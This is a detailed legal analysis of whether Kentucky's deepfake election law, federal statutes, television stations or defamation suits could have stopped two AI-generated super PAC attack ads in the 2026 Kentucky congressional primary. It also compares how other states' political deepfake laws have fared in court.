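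MAGA KY and Kentucky 4th PAC could still argue that the law did not cover their ads. Section 1 of the same act defines "generative artificial intelligence" as a system used to produce synthetic audio, images, text and video. That term would clearly have covered both ads, but the legislature chose a different one for elections. *Synthetic Content, Real Regulations* (McCoy and Ovtchinnikova, 2024) notes that Washington State's law, which Kentucky's closely resembles, covers GAN techniques "or other digital technology." Kentucky's version lacks that last phrase. If a judge took the omission as deliberate, the candidate would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence which kind of software made the ad. MAGA KY disclosed in its label that it had used AI but did not specify the method, and the ad's makers were the people most likely to know it.

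The definition also requires that the manipulated recording leave a reasonable person with a "fundamentally different understanding or impression" than they would get from "the unaltered, original version." A court can apply this test to a doctored speech by playing the real recording and then the fake. The test is harder to apply to these ads because nobody had filmed Massie and the two congresswomen at a hotel, or Gallrein in a firefight with Trump. If software generated those scenes from a written description or a few photographs, there was no original version to compare them with.

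Other wording supports the same reading. The law refers to a recording that someone has "manipulated," and KRS 117.322 to a candidate whose appearance "is altered." A strict judge could conclude that the rule covers edited footage but not invented footage, and this reading fits the text better. A more generous judge could argue from the law's purpose that this would exempt the most complete fabrications, which the legislature can hardly have wanted when it declared an emergency over fraudulent misrepresentations. That judge could also compare the fake with any real images the software started from, although a photograph is neither an audio nor a video recording.

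"Realistic" is the easier test for the throuple ad to meet. WUKY (2026) described its images as "edited in the style of an expose," and the simulated security footage is meant to look real. The foxhole ad's rally clip could also pass for a real event. The battlefield clip, in which Trump shoots at unseen enemies, could qualify if "realistic" means that the picture looks like camera footage, but not if it means that a viewer could believe the event took place.

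Gallrein's side had also weakened his position on this point. His spokesperson circulated the veteran's statement calling the ad a "Disneyland AI cartoon," which Kentucky 4th PAC's lawyers could have quoted to show that even Gallrein's supporters did not find the scene realistic. Massie had the same problem to a lesser degree. He called the throuple ad "so ridiculous," but in the same remarks he predicted that older voters would think it was real.

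### Was the throuple ad's label good enough?

A label that gives clear and conspicuous disclosure is a complete defense to a claim under KRS 117.322. Under KRS 117.001, labeled content does not even count as synthetic media.

Because of this overlap, the section leaves unclear who has to prove whether a label was adequate. A sponsor normally has to prove a defense, so MAGA KY would have had to show that its label was adequate. But if the absence of a label is part of the definition of synthetic media, Massie might have had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the label was inadequate.

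The wording of MAGA KY's label was probably adequate, because the law prescribes no specific wording and the label told viewers that the ad was made with AI. Its appearance is more doubtful, because the law requires a disclosure that viewers are likely to notice, and this one was a line of small type at the bottom of the picture.

The law also sets no minimum size or duration for the label. A judge would have to watch the ad and decide whether ordinary viewers would notice the label, which might depend on how long it stayed up and what was behind it. If Massie had won in court, MAGA KY would have had to make the label more prominent but could have kept running the ad.

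Gallrein had the better legal case on this point because the foxhole ad, the less notorious of the two, had no apparent label.

### Does federal law displace the rule?

Even if a court decided that an ad met every definition, the super PAC could argue that Kentucky had no power to regulate it. Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also reserve a whole subject for itself. The Federal Election Campaign Act does this broadly, with provisions that "supersede and preempt any provision of State law" on elections to federal office.

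Courts read the clause more narrowly than that. An FEC regulation lists the subjects on which federal law displaces state law, including the disclosure of spending by federal candidates and political committees. It also lists subjects left to the states, such as voter registration, voting fraud and ballot theft. Neither list includes state-required AI labels.

Kentucky has already lost one case of this kind, involving the same House seat. In 1993, the campaign committee of Jim Bunning, who then held the seat, conducted a $1,400 statewide poll. The state's election finance regulator suspected that Bunning was testing a run for governor and subpoenaed the questions. Bunning sued. In *James Bunning v. Commonwealth of Kentucky* (1994), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Kentucky, held that federal law barred the investigation because the state was trying to impose its own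 spending and disclosure rules on a federal committee.

Two later decisions about New Hampshire involved a requirement closer to an AI label. The state required anyone making a "push poll," a call that looks like a survey but spreads damaging information about a candidate, to say which candidate the call was meant to help. In *Advisory Opinion 2012-10* (2012), the Federal Election Commission concluded that the state could not apply this rule to calls made for federal candidates or federal political committees, because it added a disclaimer requirement to spending that federal law already regulated. The commissioners could not agree on calls made for other nonprofits if the calls did not urge a vote. The part they agreed on is the relevant one here because super PACs are federal political committees.

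New Hampshire's attorney general tried to enforce the law against a congressman's committee anyway. The state argued that it was only requiring a disclaimer, not regulating spending. In *New Hampshire Attorney General v. Bass Victory Committee* (2014), the New Hampshire Supreme Court accepted that courts read the federal clause narrowly but still ruled against the state. It also rejected an argument based on the subjects left to the states, which it took to concern the voting process itself.

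An AI label differs from the push-poll disclaimer because it reveals how someone made the pictures, not who paid for them. The New Hampshire judges treated the disclaimer as a disclosure of campaign spending because it revealed who was paying for the call. A candidate could argue that federal campaign finance law therefore doesn't govern AI labels, especially since Congress has set no AI label rule for the state's rule to conflict with.

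In *Krikorian v. Ohio Election Commission* (2010), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio left open how far states can police the content of ads in House races. David Krikorian, a candidate, had accused Representative Jean Schmidt of taking "blood money" from Turkish government-sponsored political committees, and Ohio's election commission reprimanded him under a state law against false campaign statements. Krikorian sued, arguing that federal law displaced the Ohio law. The judge dismissed the suit because a state appeal had been pending when Krikorian filed it.

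McCoy and Ovtchinnikova, who advise campaigns at the law firm Venable, thought it unlikely that Minnesota could legally apply its deepfake law to ads about federal candidates, even though the law expressly covers those candidates. Kentucky could reasonably argue that paying for an ad is different from making its pictures, but courts ruled against the states in the most similar cases, and the super PACs would probably have won.

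Combined with the exception for independent expenditures, this leaves very little of the rule for super PACs. In a race for governor or the legislature, the exception exempts any super PAC ad that calls for a candidate's election or defeat. In a race for Congress, a candidate can perhaps avoid the exception by arguing that it covers only nonfederal candidates. But Kentucky's rule would then restrict super PAC ads more in federal races than in state ones, and federal races are where federal law is most likely to displace it.

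### Did anyone sue, and has the law changed?

Neither Massie nor Gallrein is known to have sued under KRS 117.322. A spokesperson for Attorney General Russell Coleman told WVXU that a campaign that thought an ad was illegal could file a civil complaint in its local circuit court, but did not say that the law covered these ads. Only candidates can sue under the section, so Coleman's office could not use it to bring a case.

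The candidates had little reason to sue. Massie would have been asking for a bigger label on an ad he considered "disgusting and defamatory," with a real chance of losing and having to pay MAGA KY's lawyers. Gallrein had more to gain from a label, but he faced the same problems with the exception and with federal law.

The legislature has since amended the section without addressing any of these problems. The version in force since July 15, 2026 differs by one phrase, which came from House Bill 757, according to the Legislative Research Commission's *General Assembly Action 2026 Regular Session* (2026). A media outlet that alters an ad so that it becomes synthetic media is now liable only if it acted "with intent to deceive or mislead." The change gives broadcasters and websites slightly more protection but does not affect the groups that pay for ads.

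A separate law that took effect on the same date amended KRS 121.015 to raise some campaign finance thresholds from $100 to $200. The amended statute still defines an independent expenditure the same way and still limits "candidate" to nonfederal office.

A tougher proposal, House Bill 63, was in draft by October 2025 for the 2026 session (Kentucky General Assembly, 2025). It proposed allowing civil suits over deepfakes, with three years to file them, and making it a crime to spread a deepfake with intent to harass, threaten or alarm. The proposed offense applies only to "a natural person," so it could cover the people who run a super PAC but not the super PAC itself.

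## Could federal law or a defamation suit have stopped the ads?

Neither federal law nor a defamation suit was likely to stop the ads before the May 19 primary. The federal law that Marjorie Taylor Greene cited covers sexual images, and neither ad is reported to have contained any. Federal election law has no rule on AI in campaign ads, and the agency that enforces it could not have acted in the spring of 2026. Massie had a defamation claim that a court might have taken seriously, but a ruling would have come long after the vote. A lawyer's letter to the television stations had the best chance of working in time, but neither side is known to have sent one.

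### The Take It Down Act

Greene based her argument on the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on May 19, 2025, exactly a year before the primary. The Daily Beast quoted her as writing that the law covers "intimate images of minors or non-consenting adults, including AI-generated imagery." That is a fair summary, but the throuple ad doesn't seem to contain an intimate image.

The act makes it a crime to knowingly publish a "digital forgery" of someone without their consent, if certain other conditions are met. The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) defines a digital forgery as an "intimate visual depiction" made with AI or other technology that a reasonable person could not distinguish from a real one. It takes the meaning of "intimate visual depiction" from a 2022 law, the U.S. Code's *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*. To qualify under that law, a picture must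 show one of the following:

- a person's uncovered genitals, pubic area or anus, or a woman's nipple
- sexual fluids on or from a person's body
- a person engaging in sexually explicit conduct, which the U.S. Code defines by a list of real or simulated sex acts

The list doesn't include holding hands, having dinner or checking into a hotel. The ad implies that Massie and the two congresswomen then go to a room together, but the law covers only what a picture depicts. The ad clearly did not fit the definition unless it included footage that no reporter described, though WVXU called the question unclear.

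The act might not have covered even an explicit version of the ad. It applies only to publishing through an "interactive computer service," which means most websites and apps, so it would not have reached a television broadcast. It also excludes anything that is "a matter of public concern." The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) traces that phrase to Supreme Court decisions on free speech, where it includes political subjects even when the speech is inappropriate or controversial. MAGA KY would have argued that a congressman's loyalty to his party was a matter of public concern.

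Greene also urged Massie to sue, but the act creates crimes, which only the government can prosecute. The penalty for a forgery of an adult is a fine, up to two years in prison, or both. The 2022 law does let people sue for their actual losses or a fixed $150,000, and lets a judge order the images withdrawn. But it uses the same definition of an intimate image, and the Congressional Research Service considers it unsettled whether the law covers AI-made images. The DEFIANCE Act, a bill the U.S. Senate has passed, would extend the 2022 law to sexual deepfakes, but that would not have helped Massie either.

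The act's other main provision requires social media sites to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Congress gave the sites a year to set up a removal process, and that year ended on the day of the primary.

Massie had voted against the law that Greene wanted to use on his behalf. The House passed it 409 to 2, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Passes the House, Heads to President Trump's Desk*. The Daily Dot's *Congress overwhelmingly passes bill criminalizing AI revenge videos* identified the two who voted no as Massie and Eric Burlison of Missouri.

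Nobody is known to have claimed that the act covered the foxhole ad, which shows a clothed man running.

### The Federal Election Commission

Federal law requires a super PAC's ad to identify who paid for it and state that no candidate authorized it. In a television ad, a voice must also say that the group is responsible for the content, and a written version of that statement must stay on screen for at least four seconds, in letters at least 4% of the picture's height.

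No federal rule required an AI label or set its size, so MAGA KY could make its label as small as it liked, and Kentucky 4th PAC could leave one out. The "paid for by" line names only the group that bought the ad. Viewers of the foxhole ad would have learned from it that Kentucky 4th PAC had paid, but not that nearly all the money came from Tamarack Aspen.

The closest thing to a federal ban on political deepfakes is a much older rule against impersonating a campaign. One part bars federal candidates and their agents from pretending to speak for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. The other part applies to everyone, but bars only posing as a candidate or party to raise money.

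In July 2023 the consumer group Public Citizen petitioned the FEC for a regulation applying this rule to deepfakes. More than 2,000 public comments followed, according to Lindenbaum and Broussard's *Statement on Interpretive Rule Regarding 52 U.S.C. § 30124*. In September 2024 the commissioners voted 3–1, with two abstentions, against writing a regulation, according to *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* by the AAPC, a trade association of political consultants. They then voted 5–1 for an interpretive rule, which explains how an agency reads existing law.

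The FEC's *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024) concludes that the ban on fraudulently posing as another campaign is "technology neutral," so it applies whether a person uses AI, a forged signature or an ordinary lie. This interpretive rule binds nobody and creates no new duties, and the commission's chairman warned reporters not to mistake it for a new prohibition.

The ban does not cover either Kentucky ad. The first part does not apply because MAGA KY and Kentucky 4th PAC were not candidates, and a truly independent super PAC is not a candidate's agent. The second part does not apply because neither ad is reported to have asked for money. More basically, neither group pretended to be the other side. An ad that accuses Massie of betraying Trump is obviously not from Massie. The ban would cover a campaign's staff phoning voters with a clone of an opponent's voice, for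 example.

Public Citizen's *FEC's Spineless 'Compromise' Proposal Leaves U.S. Elections Vulnerable* reads the ban more broadly, arguing that existing law already prohibits fraudulent deepfakes and that the commission should have said so plainly. This argument has some merit when a deepfake shows a candidate saying something he never said, because the ad's maker is then, in a sense, speaking as the candidate. But a narrator speaks the lines that reporters quoted from the Kentucky ads. Even on Public Citizen's reading, it would be hard to say that either group had spoken for the man it was attacking.

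The FEC also could not enforce federal campaign finance law. Enforcement actions need the approval of four of its six commissioners, and it has had fewer than four since the spring of 2025, when resignations and Trump's firing of the Democrat Ellen Weintraub left it without a quorum. Only Dara Lindenbaum and Shana Broussard, both Democrats, remained. In early October 2026, CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026) reported that the agency still lacked a quorum.

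The FEC may soon regain its quorum. Greenwood (2026), in *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, reported that the Senate Rules Committee approved two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on December 1. The full Senate was due to vote on them on the evening of December 7, and Greenwood (2026), in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*, expected them to be confirmed. They would inherit more than 300 unresolved cases, about a third of which are close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. Like any other, the Campaign Legal Center's complaint about Kentucky 4th PAC's hidden donor needs four votes, and the commission often deadlocks along party lines.

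Even a full FEC would have been too slow to act on the throuple ad, which came out 15 days before the primary. Anyone accused in an FEC complaint gets 15 days to respond before the commissioners can vote to pursue the case.

### What the television stations could do

Stations have different duties toward candidates and super PACs. Federal communications law requires a station to sell reasonable amounts of airtime to candidates for federal office and bars it from censoring a candidate's own ad, even if the ad contains lies. Because stations cannot censor these ads, the Supreme Court ruled in 1959 that people cannot sue a station for defamation over what a candidate says in one.

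These rules don't cover ads from outside groups. A station may refuse a super PAC's ad for almost any reason, and if it runs a defamatory one, the victim can sue both the station and the group. Stations could refuse the throuple ad because MAGA KY made it, but they would have had to run it if Gallrein's own campaign had made it.

Candidates who want an ad taken down therefore often send stations a cease-and-desist letter, a lawyer's demand that threatens legal action. Davis Wright Tremaine (2010), a law firm writing for broadcasters and cable operators, recommended that stations forward the letter to the ad's sponsor and ask for proof of the ad's claims, which helps show that the station did not act recklessly. The firm advised that a station generally needs to drop an ad only if it might be defamatory, for example by falsely alleging crime, dishonesty or "immoral conduct." Complaints about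 how an ad describes a candidate's position on a bill usually don't meet that standard.

Kentucky stations have not been quick to drop ads when candidates object. When Daniel Cameron ran for governor in 2023, his campaign told five stations to drop an attack ad about his hiring, and they refused, according to Forward Kentucky. In March 2026 Representative Andy Barr, then running for the Senate, wrote to every cable and broadcast station in the state to get them to drop an ad accusing him of voting to protect illegal immigrants from deportation. No station had replied by the next day, according to the Washington Examiner's *Andy Barr seeks to thwart 'patently false' Kentucky Senate ad* (2026). The group behind the ad accused Barr of trying to censor the truth. Both disputes were about how an ad described something the candidate had really done.

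A case in Tennessee that summer was closer to the throuple ad. The American Exceptionalism Institute ran an AI-generated ad in which a likeness of Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor, partied with drug company executives while a jingle claimed they had paid her to pass their bill. The group had spent nearly $500,000 on airtime around Nashville, according to Axios' *Sen. Blackburn fights AI-generated attack ad* (2026). On July 27, Blackburn's lawyer wrote to the group, calling the ad a false accusation of bribery. By the next day, the cable company Comcast and the cable ad seller Viamedia had pulled it, her spokesperson told the Nashville Scene.

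Massie could have made a similar demand. A false report of an affair is an accusation of immoral conduct, and MAGA KY could not have supplied proof of an event it had made up. But Tennessee is an imperfect comparison. The account of why the companies dropped the ad there comes from Blackburn's side. The companies may also have worried about a Tennessee law that makes running an unlabeled deepfake of a candidate a misdemeanor, whereas MAGA KY's ad had a label.

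Gallrein would have had a weaker argument, because the foxhole ad's central charge was that he had abandoned Trump's party, and he had left it. He could have pointed instead to the missing label and the insult to his military service.

No report has emerged of either campaign asking a station to drop either ad. Gallrein's side addressed its public demand to Massie instead. The stations might have been a better target, since they could stop the broadcasts and could be sued if they continued. In 2024, Eric Hovde, a Republican Senate candidate in Wisconsin, sued both a super PAC and media companies over an attack ad, WPR reported. A letter to the stations would not have removed the throuple ad from social media, however.

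In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, proposed a rule on AI in political ads but did not adopt it. The rule would have required broadcasters to ask ad buyers whether their ads contained AI-generated content and, if so, to disclose it on air and in their public files. Cable and satellite companies would have had to do the same for programming they originate. The rule would not have banned any ads or covered online ads.

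The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, argued that the FCC had no legal power to do this. FIRE (2024) noted that the FEC was responsible for campaign messages and was already considering the issue. That same month, the FEC decided not to issue its own regulation. Brendan Carr, who had voted against the FCC's proposal, became FCC chairman in January 2025, and the rule is not known to have gone further. In June 2026, Axios still described disclosing AI in campaign ads as voluntary.

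### What a defamation suit would have to prove

Massie called the throuple ad "disgusting and defamatory," according to WUKY. To win a defamation suit, he would have to show that MAGA KY made a false statement of fact about him that damaged his reputation. As a public figure, he would also have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that MAGA KY knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court established this standard, called actual malice, for public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964 to prevent them from silencing critics with lawsuits over honest mistakes.

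Most politicians who sue for defamation lose because they must prove actual malice, and it is hard to prove what someone was thinking. It is easier with a deepfake, because a group that orders a video of a meeting that never took place knows the video is false. MAGA KY's own label amounts to an admission of this. The parties would instead argue about whether the ad stated a fact at all.

The leading case is *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision. *Hustler*, a pornographic magazine, had printed a fake liquor ad in which the televangelist Jerry Falwell described losing his virginity to his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom labeled the ad a parody, not to be taken seriously. A jury rejected Falwell's libel claim because nobody could reasonably have understood the ad as describing real events, but it awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress.

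The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award. It held that a public figure who sues over emotional distress instead of defamation must still show that the publication contained a false statement of fact and that the publisher acted with actual malice. The justices worried about political cartoons, which are often cruel on purpose, and saw no workable way to separate the outrageous ones from the rest.

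*Falwell* protects a parody because reasonable people would not believe it, though the case is often taken to mean that parody is immune. A "parody" or "satire" label on a publication is only one piece of evidence about whether reasonable people would believe it.

### Massie against MAGA KY

Massie's best argument would be that the throuple ad is much more believable than the one in *Hustler*. MAGA KY showed a plausible affair in what looked like security-camera footage, in a medium that many viewers only half watch, so they could easily miss a line of small type.

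The label's wording is also weak. "Created with artificial intelligence" describes how someone made the pictures, but a group could also use AI to re-enact a real event. Only the word "satirical" suggests that the affair was invented. The narrator's phrase "worse than adultery" leaves it unclear whether an affair happened.

MAGA KY would reply that a court has to consider the whole ad, and that the narration turns the affair into a metaphor for Massie's votes. Calling those votes a betrayal is an opinion, which nobody can prove false. The group would also quote Massie's "so ridiculous" remark. His warning about older voters would be of limited help to him, because the test is how a reasonable viewer would understand the ad, not whether it fooled some people.

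The label would therefore support both Massie's claim that MAGA KY knew the scene was false and MAGA KY's claim that it never presented the scene as true. MAGA KY could also use the label to dispute actual malice, by arguing that a group that labels its ad satire does not intend anyone to take it literally.

MAGA KY would probably have won, mainly because its script makes clear early on that the ad is a joke. But this is a closer case than *Falwell*, and a judge could reasonably have left it to a jury. Massie would have a stronger case over a version of the clip that circulated online without the narration or the label, but he would have to sue whoever had edited it.

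Ocasio-Cortez and Omar could also have sued, because defamation law, unlike Kentucky's deepfake statute, is not limited to candidates for office in Kentucky. As public figures, they would have faced the same tests.

### Gallrein against Kentucky 4th PAC

Gallrein would have had a harder time, even though the foxhole ad had no apparent label. Defamation law doesn't require a label, so the test is still whether viewers would take the scene as fact, and the battlefield clip is plainly unreal. The "Disneyland AI cartoon" statement would have hurt him here too.

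The narrator's line that Gallrein "tucked his tail and ran" would probably count as rhetorical exaggeration, which courts protect. It also refers to a real event, his departure from the party in 2016.

Gallrein would have had a stronger claim over the rally clip, which is easier to believe, but leaving a rally early does little harm to a reputation, even in a Republican primary. His most serious complaint would be that the two clips together imply he was a coward in combat, which would be a grave and false accusation against a retired SEAL. To win on that claim, he would have to persuade a court that viewers took the ad to be about his service, and that Kentucky 4th PAC either meant it that way or knew viewers would take it that way. The ad refers to Trump throughout, so it reads more naturally as being about Gallrein's politics.

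### Why a suit could not have worked in time

A defamation suit is a way to get money after the damage is done. American courts very rarely order someone to stop saying something before a trial has found it unlawful, because such an order is a prior restraint, which the First Amendment almost always forbids. Massie had 15 days, and even a strong case would have taken many months.

Suing also carries a financial risk, because a 2022 Kentucky law lets defendants sued over speech on a public issue ask for early dismissal and recover their legal fees if they succeed.

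Neither man is known to have sued for defamation, but it isn't too late. Kentucky allows one year to sue for libel or slander, so claims over the throuple ad's first broadcasts would expire around the beginning of May 2027, and those over the foxhole ad about a month earlier. A suit could not change the result of the primary, but it could force MAGA KY to explain under oath how it made its ad and what it wanted viewers to believe.

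### Bills in Congress

The main federal proposal is the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which has sponsors from both parties. It would ban any person or group, including super PACs, from knowingly using deceptive AI-generated audio or video of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money. The candidate could ask a federal court for damages and an order to stop the ad. Under Kentucky's law, by contrast, a candidate can only get the ad labeled.

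But the bill exempts satire and parody. MAGA KY would have claimed that exemption for an ad it had already labeled satirical, and Kentucky 4th PAC could have claimed it for the battlefield scene. A judge would then have faced much the same question as in a defamation case, but could have acted before the vote. In cases about similar state laws, courts have begun to address the separate question of whether the First Amendment allows judges to do that.

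A companion proposal, the AI Transparency in Elections Act, would have required AI labels on political ads. The Senate Rules Committee approved both bills in May 2024, but neither passed the Senate before that Congress ended. Sponsors reintroduced the Protect Elections bill in 2025. It went to committees in both chambers and had not advanced by May 26, 2026, a week after Massie's defeat, according to Gerbo (2026) in The Washington Times. Neither chamber is known to have passed it since.

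Any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then take over the Senate, and Axios reported in June that they wanted to require disclosure of AI. Their bill would still have to pass the House, and Trump, whose advisers founded MAGA KY, would have to sign it unless Congress could override a veto.

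## Would a stricter state law survive in court?

A Kentucky ban on political deepfakes would probably not survive in court. A law requiring a readable AI label on paid election ads would have a better chance, though no federal appeals court is known to have decided whether the First Amendment allows one. By December 2026, federal judges had ruled against deepfake laws in California, Hawaii and Montana. Minnesota's ban was still in force, but only because no court had yet decided whether it was constitutional.

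### Why the Constitution protects political lies

The Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that the First Amendment has no general exception for lies, and struck down a federal law against falsely claiming to have won military medals. States can still punish lies that cause a recognized legal harm, such as defamation and fraud. But the justices did not want the government to list subjects on which lying is a crime, because officials could then prosecute only unpopular speakers. They preferred to let people answer lies with the truth.

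A law that restricts speech because of its subject usually has to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test. The state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than that interest requires. Courts readily accept that fair elections are a compelling interest, so states tend to lose because their laws restrict too much speech.

### The Ohio ruling that binds federal courts in Kentucky

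The most important precedent for Kentucky began in 2010, when the anti-abortion group Susan B. Anthony List issued a press release accusing Representative Steven Driehaus of Ohio of voting for "taxpayer-funded abortion" because he had voted for the Affordable Care Act. Driehaus complained to the Ohio Elections Commission under a state law against knowingly or recklessly false statements about candidates. A first offense carried up to six months in prison or a $5,000 fine. A commission panel found probable cause that the group had broken the law, and the group sued.

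The Sixth Circuit struck the law down. Chief Judge R. Guy Cole (2016), in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, found five faults with it:

- The commission might not reach a decision before the vote, while an early finding of probable cause could damage a campaign that had done nothing wrong.
- Nobody screened out frivolous complaints, so candidates could use them to tie up their opponents.
- The law covered trivial lies, such as one about a candidate's shoe size.
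- It applied to businesses that merely carried a message, such as a billboard company.
- It could hurt speakers who had not broken it, yet fail to stop in time those who had.

Kentucky's deepfake law avoids most of these faults. A judge decides each case, trivial fakes don't count, stations are mostly exempt, and the risk of paying the other side's lawyers discourages frivolous suits. But the law shares Ohio's timing problem, because it sets no deadline for a ruling.

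Federal district judges in Kentucky must follow the Sixth Circuit. State judges, who would hear a candidate's suit under KRS 117.322, don't have to follow it, but they must follow the Supreme Court decisions that Cole relied on. Opponents of a deepfake law usually go to federal court before anyone has enforced it and sue the officials in charge of enforcement. Kentucky's law puts no official in charge of enforcement, which may be one reason nobody is known to have challenged it.

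### Bans, labels and court orders

State deepfake laws differ mainly in what happens to someone who runs an unlabeled deepfake.

| Type of law | Examples | Effect on an unlabeled deepfake | First Amendment rulings by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | California (AB 2839), Minnesota, Texas | Running it is illegal | California's law unconstitutional; none on Minnesota's |
| Required label | Hawaii, Montana, Michigan | Leaving the label off is illegal | Hawaii's law unconstitutional; Montana's probably so |
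| Label by court order | Kentucky | A candidate can ask a judge to order a label | None known |

Most states with election deepfake laws have chosen labels over bans. *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind* (Curi and Deehan, 2026) cites a June count by the National Conference of State Legislatures, which listed 29 states with laws in effect and two more, California and Hawaii, whose laws courts had struck down. Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for a set period before an election, Maryland bans them all year, and the others require disclosure. *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026) reported a later count of about 31 states in October, which probably includes the two that lost in court.

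### California and Hawaii

California's ban, AB 2839, followed a parody video about Kamala Harris. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts videos as "Mr Reagan," published a mock campaign ad in which an AI copy of Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire." He labeled it a parody, but Elon Musk shared it without saying it was one. Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video and signed the ban in September. Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case summary by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

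The California law applied to ads in the 120 days before an election, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024). It barred realistic fakes that were "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, and anyone who received one could sue for damages. Satire was legal only if it carried a label, and the required lettering was so large that it would often have filled the screen.

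Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked the law in October 2024 and ruled it unconstitutional the following August in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). He found that it discriminated by viewpoint because it punished deepfakes that hurt a candidate but not those that helped one. He also found that it went well beyond defamation law, since it required no actual harm and let almost anyone sue. Finally, he found it too vague. When he asked whether it covered the Harris video, the state's lawyer took no position.

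Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and cited the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire, but he ruled against California because it had not shown that milder measures would fail. California's expert argued that deepfakes spread too fast for anyone to correct. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to the chatbot Grok and to Community Notes, which lets X users attach corrections to posts. That argument is reasonable for social media, but it would be much weaker for the Kentucky ads, because nobody can attach a note to a television commercial.

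The labeling requirement also failed. California compared it to campaign finance disclosures, which face an easier test than strict scrutiny. Mendez rejected the comparison and wrote that a compulsory disclaimer on parody "would kill the joke."

His order protects only the people and groups that sued. California appealed in September 2025, but the briefs that Kohls's lawyers describe concern AB 2655, a companion law that required large websites to remove deepfakes. Mendez had ruled against that law too, though without deciding the First Amendment question, according to Legal Newsline. No appeals court decision is known. In 2024 the Los Angeles Times noted that another California law, which requires candidates and political action committees to disclose AI in their ads, was still on the books. That law is closer to what Kentucky would need than anything Mendez struck down.

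The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) treats Hawaii's law as a label rule rather than a ban, because the law allowed any deepfake that carried a suitable label. The label had to stay up for the whole video, in letters as large as the largest text on screen, so MAGA KY's line of small type would not have complied. A first offense was a petty misdemeanor. The satirical website The Babylon Bee challenged the law along with Dawn O'Brien. O'Brien opposed Hawaii's governor, Josh Green, and wanted to post an AI image of Trump endorsing him, but she said she would not post it if she had to add a disclaimer.

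On January 30, 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii ruled for the plaintiffs in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026). She found that the law discriminated "based on content and speaker," as quoted in The Washington Times. The law exempted broadcasters and most online services.

### Minnesota

Minnesota's 2023 law makes it a crime to spread a deepfake in the 90 days before an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. It covers only fakes so realistic that a reasonable person would believe them. Under a 2024 amendment, state and local candidates who break the law forfeit their nomination or office.

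Kohls also challenged this law, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted Musk's unlabeled copy of the Harris video. On February 9, 2026, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, refused to block the law while the case continued. The judges held that Kohls had no right to sue, because a video he labels as parody is not one that a reasonable person would take as fact, according to the opinion excerpted in the Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). Franson, who had voted for the law, could sue, but she had waited sixteen months to do so.

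On this reasoning, the word "satirical" might have kept the throuple ad outside Minnesota's ban. But Kohls had labeled his video "PARODY", while MAGA KY's label was much less prominent. In a petition for a rehearing, Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) argued that the judges had misread the law even in his case, because the ban depends only on how realistic a video is, and his label was in the title, not in the video. The court denied the petition.

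Minnesota also weakened its own evidence. Strict scrutiny would require the state to show that answering deepfakes with the truth doesn't work, and its attorney general submitted an expert's statement to that effect. The judge excluded the statement, which cited a journal article that ChatGPT had invented, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's case page, *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024, since updated).

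Musk's company X Corp. is challenging Minnesota's law in a separate suit. Judge Laura Provinzino rejected its first attempt because X had not shown that it ever spread deepfakes to influence an election, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. X amended its complaint, and Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reported that the state had asked her to dismiss the new version too.

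### Montana

The Montana case is the most worrying for anyone who wants Kentucky to require labels. Montana's law applied in the 60 days before an election to AI content that depicted a candidate or party "with the intent to injure" their reputation or otherwise deceive a voter. "It doesn't prohibit that from going up. It just requires disclosure," the law's sponsor, state senator Janet Ellis, said in KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI generated political content heard in federal court*. Violators risked civil penalties and criminal prosecution.

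Dan Bartel, a former state legislator, and his political action committee sent mailers attacking legislators' voting records. Some showed candidates holding pride flags and wearing pronoun pins, and another showed a candidate pumping ten-dollar bills out of a gas pump, according to *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026) by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Bartel. Three candidates filed complaints, which were still pending months later. Just before an August 21 hearing, the state's election regulator conceded that the mailers were protected satire.

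Judge Susan Watters ruled on September 16 that the law probably violates the First Amendment, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Her order stops the state from enforcing the law against Bartel and his committee while the case continues, but it still applies to everyone else.

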